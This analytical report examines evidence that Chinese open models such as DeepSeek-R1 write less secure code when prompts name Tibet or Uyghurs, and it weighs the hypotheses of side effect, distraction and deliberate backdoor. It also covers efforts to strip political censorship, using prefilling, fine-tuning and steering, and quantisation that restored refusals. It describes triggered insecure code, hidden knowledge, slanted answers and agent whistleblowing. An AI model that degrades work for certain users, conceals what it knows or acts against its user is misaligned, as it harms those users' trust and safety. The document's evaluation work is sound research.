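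The 22.8% rate is a better control for the Tibetan case than the 19% rate, because its prompt differs from the Tibetan one only in not mentioning Tibet. The 22.8% and 27.2% rates both correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 250 (57 and 68), which suggests that they come from the same experiment. If so, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 points, and nearly half of the published increase came from mentioning an industrial control system.

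The rate for the Islamic State, 42.1%, is higher but harder to interpret. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for that group and 45% for Falun Gong. If the refusals were spread evenly, the 42.1% is based on about 100 answers instead of 250. But they may not have been, and the remaining tasks could then be unusually easy or hard to write securely. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing only the tasks the model completed in both conditions.

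The refusals matter for anyone building on R1 because they came from the weights. In some cases the model planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help.

In one of CrowdStrike's two examples, R1 wrote secure PayPal code when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt named a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and produced invalid code, though its response included the claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In the other example, the testers combined several triggers in a request for a website for Uyghurs. R1 built a working site but left out authentication, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When the testers repeated the request, every result had severe vulnerabilities, and 35% had weak password hashing or none. A request for a football fan site produced milder flaws,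 but CrowdStrike gave no rates for it, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was.

### Did the effect carry over to a derivative?

CrowdStrike tested one derivative, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B. DeepSeek made it by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from the American company Meta, on answers that the full R1 wrote. CrowdStrike wrote that its findings "largely translate one-to-one" to this smaller model, which often showed "even more extreme biases".

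If this is right, a model can pick up the behaviour from R1's answers without sharing its weights. That would worry a company that uses a Chinese model only to generate training examples. But smaller models may also be more easily confused by irrelevant details, whatever their training. Testing the original Llama model with the same triggers would help distinguish between these explanations. CrowdStrike's post gives no figures for the distilled model.

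The company also tested two unnamed Western open models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. It published their vulnerability rates only for prompts without triggers, so it is unclear whether mentioning Tibet makes a Western model's code worse too. According to Uren, one of the two had a rate of 16% without triggers, close to R1's 19%.

### How many answers would be enough?

An evaluator can estimate the number of answers needed before running a test. For two vulnerability rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent answers per condition is

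n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 19% and 27.2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410

CrowdStrike had 250 answers per version, which gives about 59% power to detect a difference of 8.2 points. If the trigger had no effect, two groups of 250 would still differ by at least 8.2 points about 3% of the time, which would count as significant if CrowdStrike had tested only one trigger. With the 22.8% control, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about a quarter of the time, and a reliable test would need roughly 1,500 answers per version.

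But CrowdStrike tried 120 additions to the prompt. If none of them had any effect, about six would look significant at the 5% level. Even if the true rate were 19% for all of them, the worst of the 120 would probably have a rate of about 25% by luck alone. The reported 27.2% is somewhat higher than that, so luck doesn't obviously explain all of it, but comparing it with 19% makes it look more surprising than it is. To keep the risk of any false alarm across 120 comparisons at 5%, an evaluator would need about 1,000 answers per condition.

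The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and five answers to the same task are not. A model that forgets to check a password once will probably forget again. If *m* is the number of answers per task and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number can grow by a factor of up to

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five answers per task and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.2, which raises 410 to about 900. Comparing each task with itself across the two conditions offsets some of this increase, since a difficult task is difficult in both. Even so, an evaluator with a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones.

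CrowdStrike's full data could probably settle much of this. Based on its list of additions to the prompts, CrowdStrike appears to have combined each place or group with 12 customer options, one of which was blank. Pooling those would give about 3,000 answers for Tibet and 3,000 for prompts that name no place, enough to detect an average difference of about three percentage points. Publishing the pooled rates would also address Uren's suspicion of cherry-picking.

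### An attempt to reproduce the result

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the effect as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes their four approaches. They first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent triggers and a control. They then replaced the judge's five-point scale with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. Next, they checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. Finally, they used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test by Meta and CrowdStrike that scores code by *static analysis*, where a program searches the code for known kinds of mistake without running it.

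None of these approaches showed a noticeable difference. In the programming tests, R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over all its Chinese competitors. It began refusing only when Kroiz and Singh added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

| | CrowdStrike | Kroiz and Singh, judge model | Kroiz and Singh, static analysis |
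|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Downloaded weights of the full R1 | "DeepSeek-R1" | "DeepSeek-R1" |
| Tasks | 50 | 20 | 282 samples |
| Prompts | 120 additions and a blank control | Two triggers and a control | Two triggers and a control |
| Answers per condition | 250 | 100 | 282 |
| Scoring | Scale of 1 to 5, checked against a person | Scale of 1 to 5, then yes-or-no questions | Fixed rules |
| Vulnerable answers without a trigger | 19% | 85% on the five-point scale | Not reported |
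| Effect of triggers | Up to 8.2 points in the published case | None noticeable | None noticeable |

The first attempt was too small to be strong evidence against CrowdStrike. With 100 answers per condition, it had only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates were CrowdStrike's 19% and 27.2%.

The high baseline made a trigger's effect even harder to detect. A reader of the post noticed that the judge had marked 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. If a trigger raised the odds of a vulnerability by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example, the rate would go from 85% to about 90%, and detecting that difference would take about 680 answers per condition.

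It is unclear why the baselines differ so much. Kroiz and Singh counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike's post does not give its threshold. Kroiz and Singh also warned that their lack of a security background might have affected their instructions to the judge. But the reader who first questioned the 85% went through R1's answers and concluded that the code really was very insecure, so the tasks may have been hard to do safely.

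The static analysis result is harder to dismiss because it used more samples and the word "Tibet" cannot affect how fixed rules assess code. But these rules detect known patterns and can miss a page that doesn't check who is logged in, which was the main flaw in CrowdStrike's Uyghur example. Together, the attempts make a large, general effect less likely but don't rule out an effect of a few points.

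They also don't rule out an effect that depends on details CrowdStrike did not publish. Kroiz and Singh said their lack of success might be an artefact of their approach. A better replication would use CrowdStrike's 50 tasks, its judge's instructions and the January 2025 weights, with a few triggers chosen in advance and at least 1,000 answers for each. Anyone can download R1, so the main obstacle is that the tasks and instructions are unpublished.

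### Booz Allen's test of five models

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), from the large US government contractor Booz Allen, tested later models, focusing mainly on American government customers. The models were four Chinese ones (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Its technical appendix lists eight tasks. Four asked for new code, such as a payment page or a login system, three asked for a new feature in an existing program, and one asked the model to find ten planted flaws. The testers used 27 versions of a one-line prompt and five longer descriptions of the user, and repeated some tests up to 15 times. They scored the code with static analysis, a judge model and searches for known patterns.

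The main result is the change in each model's vulnerability score when the prompt mentioned a US federal agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Booz Allen's summary was that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. The point estimates match this, but DeepSeek's 5% increase is so small that it could easily be noise. The evidence of a problem is strongest for Qwen3-Coder. Kimi K2.5 showed no change and performed best overall, which matters to Cursor's customers because Composer 2 is built on it.

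These percentages are also relative, and they describe a score rather than the share of answers with a serious flaw, so they aren't directly comparable with CrowdStrike's. If the score measures flaws per line of code, as the appendix's phrase "vulnerability density" suggests, a model could improve its score by writing more code. In *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a webinar on the study, Booz Allen's Justin Page said Claude wrote a lot more code when the customer was a federal agency.

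It is unclear how many answers each percentage is based on. The main report describes more than 2,800 trials, while the appendix describes 3,389 runs, of which Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages about 200 scored answers per model across all tasks and prompts. A very large effect can be detected with few answers. If Qwen's score were a simple rate, a rise of 130% from 19% would take it to about 44%, and 50 answers per condition would usually be enough to detect that. Detecting changes of 5% or 20% would take far more than 200 answers.

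Booz Allen's method for deciding how often to repeat a test could also mislead. Its staff said in the webinar that when their system found a possible effect, it ran more tests of that effect than originally planned. This is a sensible way to explore, but the final figure will tend to exaggerate the effect if it includes the answers that first suggested it, because those answers were partly due to chance. Reporting only results from a fresh set of tests would avoid this.

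Some of the longer user descriptions were poorly matched. The neutral description told the model only that it was a senior software engineer and should build the project. The American description added that the code would undergo "rigorous security review" and had to meet named US security standards. A model that follows instructions should write safer code given these requirements, whatever it associates with the United States. The appendix labels its main chart as a comparison between no trigger and the one-line federal agency prompt, which does not have this problem. The appendix also includes a Chinese description with similar security requirements, which would be a much better match for the American one.

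Booz Allen also measured refusals on mock US government tasks involving China, such as detecting a Chinese hacking group or building an app for Chinese whistleblowers. The average refusal rate was 2% for Claude and between 8% and 80% for the Chinese models. To check whether the models objected to China as a target and not to military or police work in general, the testers wrote versions about Russia. This is a good control, but they list no Russian version of the whistleblower app or of a secure messaging app for Uyghurs. They also write in the appendix that every Chinese vendor's model refused the China version "in all cases", which does not fit an average refusal rate of 8%.

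Booz Allen wrote that the models did not insert backdoors and that it had no proof anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommended banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. It described its results as a snapshot from a single experiment. That seems weak support for banning every model from one country, especially when one of the four models showed no change in code quality.

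### How much do models vary for harmless reasons?

A difference in the code a model writes for different users is more meaningful if the test also shows how much the code varies by chance. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, using 30.7 million programs from seven American and French models. They told each model to take on a gender, nationality or occupation, then gave it ordinary programming tasks. They checked whether the programs passed their tests and how closely the code resembled a reference solution.

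Nationality seemed to matter most at first. The averages for different countries were further apart than those for genders or occupations in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. The researchers then shuffled the labels among the answers to each task 1,000 times and measured the spread again. Shuffling breaks any real link between a country and the code, so whatever spread remains is noise. They compared the two:

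ratio = observed spread / spread after shuffling

The median ratio for countries was 1.00, so the typical difference was no larger than chance would produce. The median ratio for occupations was 1.29, but the effect was tiny, and the occupations that did best varied by model.

Eren and colleagues did not measure security or test any Chinese models, so their results do not contradict CrowdStrike's. But their method would work well on CrowdStrike's data. Shuffling the 121 labels within each task would show whether the triggers as a group have any effect before anyone looks for the worst one.

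In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) described the user instead of giving the model an identity, which is closer to how a customer would appear in a prompt. They compared 18 descriptions of Brazilian, Indian and Spanish developers with a neutral prompt on 1,055 programming puzzles. When the prompt described the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.5 percentage points fewer puzzles on average, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b did 3.4 to 5.7% better. They found no systematic pattern in security flaws. But programming puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases, so a model has few chances to make the mistakes CrowdStrike was looking for.

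An irrelevant description can therefore raise or lower a Western model's coding score by a few points, even though the model has had no Chinese political training. A study of a Chinese model should also test Western models with the same triggers and publish those results.

### Side effect, distraction or intent?

If R1 does write weaker code for some customers, CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it specifically to do so. CrowdStrike suggests that the behaviour is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. This would resemble *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. CrowdStrike speculates that R1 learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association affected its code.

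The Islamic State result fits the negative association explanation, but it weakens the case for a link with Chinese censorship. Text from almost every country condemns the Islamic State, so a model could learn that association without any political training. The best test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the political examples and one without, and give both the same coding tasks. If only the first wrote weaker code for Uyghurs, the political training would be the likely cause.

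The trigger might also distract the model. Page said in the webinar that some Chinese models, when told that their customer was a US federal agency, spent up to 150 lines of reasoning on what Chinese policy allowed. A model that does this may pay less attention to the login page. Evaluators could check whether answers with longer digressions contain more flaws, and whether an equally odd but nonpolitical detail leads to as many flaws. R1's normal performance on Kroiz and Singh's programming problems is some evidence against this explanation, though those problems did not measure security.

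Uneven training data could produce a similar pattern. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts suggested to the Washington Post that the training data might contain lower-quality code from regions such as Tibet and better code from American projects. If so, R1 should also write weaker code for other places that have few programmers but no special importance in Chinese politics, such as Bhutan. CrowdStrike's published list of triggers doesn't include any such place.

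Sabotage is the most serious possibility, and the experts quoted by the Post did not rule it out. But the two companies' results do not show one clear target. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, whom a Chinese saboteur would presumably most want to harm. Booz Allen found that Qwen3-Coder did the opposite. A general increase in ordinary mistakes would also be an unreliable method of attack, since the attacker could not know which programs had them. More specific evidence would suggest intent, such as the same exploitable flaw appearing repeatedly for one customer and almost never for others, or training examples that teach the model to write it. A deliberate backdoor could also respond only to a trigger that nobody has thought to test.

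The cause affects what a company would have to fix in a derivative. If political training is responsible, undoing that training may also improve the code. If the model learned the pattern from code in its pretraining data, correcting its political answers may not improve the code it writes for the Tibetan charity's login page. A company can measure the result without knowing the cause by running the same paired test on its derivative and the starting model. Cognition has used its own version of this test.

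## Can post-training remove political censorship?

A model that refuses to describe the Tiananmen Square killings may still contain the facts. If so, a company building on that model has to change which answers it gives but doesn't have to teach it any history. If the facts were never in the training data, removing the refusal wouldn't supply them, and the model might invent an answer.

### Does the model have the facts?

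In November 2024 a man drove into a crowd at a sports centre in the Chinese city of Zhuhai and killed 35 people. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a post by researchers in the MATS programme, describes their attempts to learn about the attack from Moonshot's Kimi K2. In one conversation the model answered that there were no credible reports of an attack. In another it gave the date and the death toll, but answered that there was no official notice of what happened to the attacker. The researchers gave up and assumed the model lacked the information. An automated investigator later wrote the opening words of the model's answer, including the attacker's name, and had the model continue from there, a technique called *prefilling*. Kimi K2's continuation included his death sentence and his execution on January 20, 2025, neither of which was in the prompt.

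In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They compiled 90 questions on 12 censored topics, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer could mention. They favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely, because an occasional true answer suggests that the model has the information.

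They then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to a deception in an earlier message. None of the examples concerned the censored topics. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts before this training, and a fine-tuned version revealed 73%. The new facts must have come from the original weights, since the training data didn't contain them.

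Training on honesty in general carried over to topics the training never mentioned, which is encouraging for a company that can't list every censored topic. But a user normally reads one answer, not ten, and none of the techniques Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated false answers.

Even ordinary chat data made the answers more truthful, so a company might weaken the censorship without trying to. But honesty fell when the team kept the same chat questions and used answers written by a DeepSeek model. A company that generates its training examples with a Chinese model could therefore introduce censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that very few examples are enough. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other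 political topics.

Removing the censorship without training on better answers is possible but riskier. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes politically sensitive prompts from others, and cancelled it while the model ran. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 72% of its answers were confabulated, and some described Pearl Harbor in response to questions about Tiananmen. Frank reports that the method worked cleanly in three other models, but the evidence is thin. Their accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and one of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which nobody had trained to follow Chinese censorship rules.

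### Two attempts on DeepSeek-R1

The two best-documented attempts both date from 2025 and started from DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect text about them, used it to find 40,000 sensitive prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on curated answers.

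Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected keywords on blocked topics, turned each into several questions and translated these into various languages. R1 wrote some of the answers and the reasoning behind them, and Microsoft's internal models wrote others. Using R1's own answers would hardly have worked if the model had lacked the facts. Microsoft also added examples of refusing harmful requests, taken from the public Tulu 3 dataset.

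| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Political training data | 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics | About 350,000 examples |
| Added safety data | None reported | 110,000 examples |
| Developer's own test | Over 1,000 multilingual examples | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages |
| Blocked-topic prompts answered in Microsoft's test | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| General ability, according to its developer | On par with R1 | On par with R1 |

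Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many prompts as R1 but doesn't give R1's own rate, which must have been about 45%. One of Microsoft's example prompts was about the pros and cons of population control. R1 replied with a paragraph praising the Chinese government's population policies, while both derivatives listed arguments on each side.

Perplexity measured more than refusals. Its model card for *R1 1776* describes using human annotators and judge models to estimate how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. In an outside test, Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 1776 censored none of them.

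Microsoft also used a judge model to score answers from 0 to 4 for how well they addressed the question. MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as R1 and 1.3 times as high as R1 1776, whose answers Hassan and colleagues describe as templated and sometimes beside the point. Microsoft was comparing its own model with a competitor's on its own private test. The score measures relevance, not accuracy, so a slanted answer that addressed the question could score well.

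Perplexity and Microsoft disagree about whether R1 1776 kept all of R1's general ability. Perplexity reported no loss in maths or reasoning, but Microsoft's model card for *MAI-DS-R1* reports a "significant regression" on a set of Chinese maths problems. Perplexity's training may have reduced the model's skill in Chinese, the language in which censorship tends to be worst. An evaluator would want to check ordinary Chinese tasks as well as political ones.

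R1 1776 may also have become less accurate on the topics it was trained to discuss. Naseh and colleagues found that they could get the original R1 to answer 97.86% of the censored prompts by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. They then compared these answers with R1 1776's on 600 prompts. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, rated the original R1 more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this result over 600 comparisons, although both judges could be biased toward some feature of R1's style. If the result is right, a company that hosts R1 could get more accurate answers by inserting a few words than by retraining a model with 671 billion parameters.

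### Quantisation brought the refusals back

A test built from a list of topics can miss topics that aren't on the list. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that doesn't need one. It starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and a prefilled opening such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", which the model continues with a list of terms. The model then writes six requests about each new term and tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half the time, the search keeps the term and uses it to find more.

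The search was first tried on Tulu-3-8B, whose training data is public. It recovered about 30 of the 36 topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss worked almost as well. With a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, however, asking directly revealed none of the Chinese political topics that the search found.

The team then searched two forms of the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, one storing each parameter in 16 bits and the other in 8. Storing parameters at lower numerical precision, called *quantisation*, makes a model cheaper to run. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit model answered. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and gave the same stock apology as the original R1. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running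 a quantised version, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one during development. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025.

Quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest of a limited set of values. Suppose fine-tuning changed a parameter by δ and the gap between neighbouring values is Δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, the chance that rounding gives the same value as it would have given before the fine-tuning is roughly

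1 − |δ| / Δ

If post-training shifts parameters by a tenth of the gap between adjacent quantised values, about 90% of them round to the same value as in a quantised copy of the starting model. The other 10% move by a full gap, so the average change survives but becomes much less precise. Rager and colleagues did not test whether this happened in R1 1776, but it would explain how quantisation could undo a small correction while hardly affecting the model's general ability.

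The result suggests that Perplexity's training had suppressed the censorship without removing it. Rounding the weights could hardly have recreated R1's stock apology from nothing, so they must still have contained what was needed to produce it. It is therefore unwise to rely on a test of one version of a derivative when customers use another. Microsoft also offers quantised weights for MAI-DS-R1, which would need their own test.

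It is unclear how much censorship the 70-billion-parameter R1, the distilled Llama model that CrowdStrike also tested, had to begin with. Rager and colleagues found that it refused many Chinese political topics, but Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers to their 10,030 prompts. Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the full R1. Rager and colleagues searched for the topics most likely to cause refusals, which could explain part of the gap. The best test would be to put the same questions to the starting model and to R1 1776, each in 16 and 8 bits. Without those results, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the 16-bit model came from Perplexity's training.

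Compression doesn't always restore censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work that used compression to find and remove the parameters most associated with censorship. The resulting models reportedly answered sensitive questions and kept most of their general ability. The article concludes that R1's censorship is "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". This seems about right, since a few words of prompting can get around the censorship, yet traces can remain after training on 40,000 prompts.

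### Is a model that answers still slanted?

When R1 censored one of Naseh's prompts, it refused outright only 2.7% of the time. In the other 97.3% of cases, it gave a stock answer favourable to China. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of R1's censorship, so it could easily miss whatever remained in a model derived from R1.

Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts, but they looked only for refusals and for stock answers given without any reasoning. They would have counted a derivative as uncensored if it reasoned at length and then wrote a slanted answer.

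This gap in testing may matter more for newer Chinese models. Frank asked successive Qwen models, in Chinese, 16 accusatory or provocative questions about Chinese politics. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 25% of them, while two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. A judge model scored the slant of the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda), and the average rose from 4.83 to 5. A company that started from Qwen3.5 could therefore report a refusal rate of zero without doing anything to reduce censorship.

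The exact slant scores may be unreliable. On another set of 96 answers, the same judge labelled 43 as evasive in the Communist Party's favour, and a human reader agreed with only 14 of those labels. But some of the slant is real. Human readers found propaganda in 94% of the Chinese answers from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a second reader largely agreed with the first. They found none in the answers from GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, whose answers were 88% accurate.

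Small tests can also mislead. Frank compared how often models censored questions about China and matching questions about Western countries. The gap for Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but only 9 points with 32. An evaluator who had used only the smaller set before training might have trained a derivative to fix a problem that was mostly noise, or credited the training with an improvement that came from asking more questions afterward.

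Censorship also varies with the language of the question. GLM-Z1, from the developer of GLM-4-9B, accurately answered all 32 of Frank's questions in English but refused some of them in Chinese. The four Chinese models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* avoided some requests without refusing them, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English.

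Omissions are harder still to detect, because every sentence in the answer may be true. When the MATS researchers' automated investigator asked Kimi K2 for the major news stories from Zhuhai in 2024, the model listed infrastructure projects and economic statistics but left out the attack that killed 35 people. A reader who hadn't heard of the attack would have no reason to doubt the answer. Models can also change a text without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, when asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, instead produced text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

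Casademunt and colleagues measured omissions by listing the relevant facts for each question and recording whether the answer mentioned, contradicted or left out each one. CAISI's score counts the party's claims that an answer repeats, so using both methods would detect what censorship adds as well as what it removes. A company could also leave some topics out of its training data and test the model on them separately. Perplexity and Microsoft both tested their models on the kinds of topics they had trained them to discuss, so their high scores are weak evidence of how the models would answer questions about an event like the Zhuhai attack, which might not be on anyone's list of topics.

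### Does the new training bring in its own slant?

A company that trains a model to contradict the Chinese government could go too far. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, though he did sign the manifesto. Both errors exaggerate his prominence in the opposition. One example can't establish a pattern, but a model trained on thousands of answers about dissidents might well learn to associate all of them with the best-known events.

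The answers about population control contain a milder hint. The question doesn't mention China, but both derivatives used its one-child policy as an example of coercion, and MAI-DS-R1 presented Scandinavia as the better example. Neither derivative mentioned India's 1970s mass sterilisation campaign. The one-child policy is the most famous case, so an unmodified American model might well have chosen it too.

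Removing censorship can avoid introducing an anti-Chinese slant. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports adjusting the internal activity of a Qwen3 model so that it stopped refusing sensitive questions. When asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the adjusted model gave a balanced answer rather than counter-propaganda. This method doesn't train the model on new political answers, so the developer's own opinions have fewer ways to influence it.

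The standard of comparison can also have a hidden slant. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from GPT-4.1-mini and checked it with a Google model. Naseh and colleagues treated OpenAI's o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased and measured how closely other models' answers matched it. Using American models as the standard matters little for questions about Tiananmen, but on a trade dispute between the United States and China, a derivative would score better for repeating an American view.

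Frank's matched questions suggest a fairer approach. They pair the Tiananmen killings with the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio, and the detention of Uyghurs with the American internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. An evaluator could ask the starting model and the derivative both questions in each pair, then check whether the derivative is equally willing in both cases to state established facts and criticise the government responsible. Including some false accusations against the Chinese government would also help, because a model that has lost its censorship should reject them, while one that has only learned to disagree with Beijing would probably accept them.

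## What did Cognition's trustworthiness evaluation test, and what did it find?

Cognition tried to correct a wider range of behaviour than Perplexity and Microsoft, which each focused on a model's political answers. It built its coding model, SWE-1.7, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and released it on July 8, 2026. In a post on X the next day, Cognition (2026) wrote that concerns about Chinese base models "are real", because Kimi K2.7 had completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse on human-rights grounds. Cognition said it had trained SWE-1.7 "specifically on trustworthiness" and that the model now matched American models on the company's evaluations.

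If this is right, Cognition's customers get most of a Chinese model's ability without its tendency to help with abuses. The published results support part of that claim.

### Three questions and very few figures

Cognition said in a later post that the evaluation tests whether a model repeats propaganda, complies with problematic requests, or writes less secure code depending on whom it is working for. The code security test resembles CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1. Cognition didn't list agent hijacking or jailbreaks, so a model could do well on all three tests and still obey instructions a stranger hid in a bug report.

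The text of Cognition's announcements gives figures for only one of the three:

| Question | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it repeat propaganda? | No figure | No figure |
| Does it comply with problematic requests? | Completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns; complied in 8 of 8 samples of a surveillance scenario | Refused in 8 of 8 samples of the same scenario |
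| Is its code less secure for some customers? | No figure | No figure |

The announcements omit the names of the American models, the number of tasks, and who or what scored the answers. The last one links to a longer account that may include some of these details.

Cognition's coding benchmark is much better documented. *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and that a Cognition researcher reviewed every task by hand. Cognition's launch post for SWE-2 adds that one version of the benchmark has 100 tasks and that each model attempted every task three times. Readers can use this information to estimate how much of a difference between two models is noise, and they need the same information to assess the claim that SWE-1.7 "matches US models."

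A reader would also need to know the language of the propaganda questions, because CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be much more censored in Chinese than in English.

For code security, "matches" could also mean either that SWE-1.7 makes as many security mistakes as an American model on average, or that its rate of mistakes varies as little from one customer to another as an American model's does. Only the second would reassure the Tibetan charity, because a model with flaws in 10% of the code it writes for bakeries and 20% of the code it writes for Tibetan charities could have the same average as a model with flaws in 15% of everyone's code.

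Showing that two rates match also takes more data than failing to find a difference. A very small test will usually find no difference, whatever the truth. Suppose a model's code is vulnerable 19% of the time for both kinds of customer, and an evaluator wants to show that any gap is smaller than five percentage points. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed per condition is

n = 2 × 0.19 × 0.81 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,050

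This gives an 80% chance of success at the conventional 5% error level. Even a successful test would show only that the gap is below five points for one kind of customer.

### What the harness adds to the test

In a follow-up to its first post, Cognition (2026) argued that evaluators have to test a coding agent in the environment where it writes code. In a chat test, the user usually states the harmful purpose in a single message, and the model answers once. A programmer might instead ask an agent to add a column to a database and schedule a nightly job, while the purpose of the database appears only in a file the agent opens later.

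*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports a test of this kind on DeepSeek V3.2 and an earlier Kimi model, K2.5. The agent works on a funding email and has access to a legal review that contains information about surveillance. K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, while DeepSeek V3.2 never did. K2.5's rate fell to zero when mundane content replaced the surveillance material, so the model was reacting to the surveillance and not to something odd about the test.

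That replacement would improve any test of refusals in a harness. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether a model declined because the software would track dissidents or because the word "surveillance" appeared in a file. According to Cognition, SWE-1.7 identified civil-rights and privacy problems when it refused, which is some evidence that it understood the request. But a model could learn to give those reasons whenever it sees a camera or a list of names. A matched task, such as software that counts visitors to a museum, would show whether it can distinguish harmful surveillance from harmless monitoring.

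An agent can also stop at many points during a task. Cognition reports that SWE-1.7 took an average of 127 steps per run on one version of FrontierCode. An agent that refuses at the first step prevents the harm, while one that refuses at step 100 may leave a nearly finished tracking tool on the user's computer. An evaluator who reads only the final message would give both the same score. A better evaluation would check what the agent left behind, as CAISI does when it looks for stolen files in its hijacking tests.

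The harness can cause a refusal. An instruction to respect privacy might be enough to make some models refuse, and a company could remove it in the next update. If Cognition ran Kimi K2.7 and SWE-1.7 with the same instructions and tools, the difference between them must come from the weights. That would be a fair test of the training, though it wouldn't show how Kimi K2.7 behaves in another company's harness.

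### What can eight samples show?

Eight samples per model are enough to show that Kimi K2.7 and SWE-1.7 behave differently in the surveillance scenario.

Suppose a model complies with probability *p* each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that it complies eight times in a row is *p*⁸. An exact 95% interval leaves out any value of *p* for which such a run would have a chance below 2.5%. The lowest value that remains is given by

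p⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.63

Kimi K2.7's true compliance rate in this scenario could therefore be as low as 63%. By the same calculation, SWE-1.7's could be as high as 37%, so the two ranges don't overlap.

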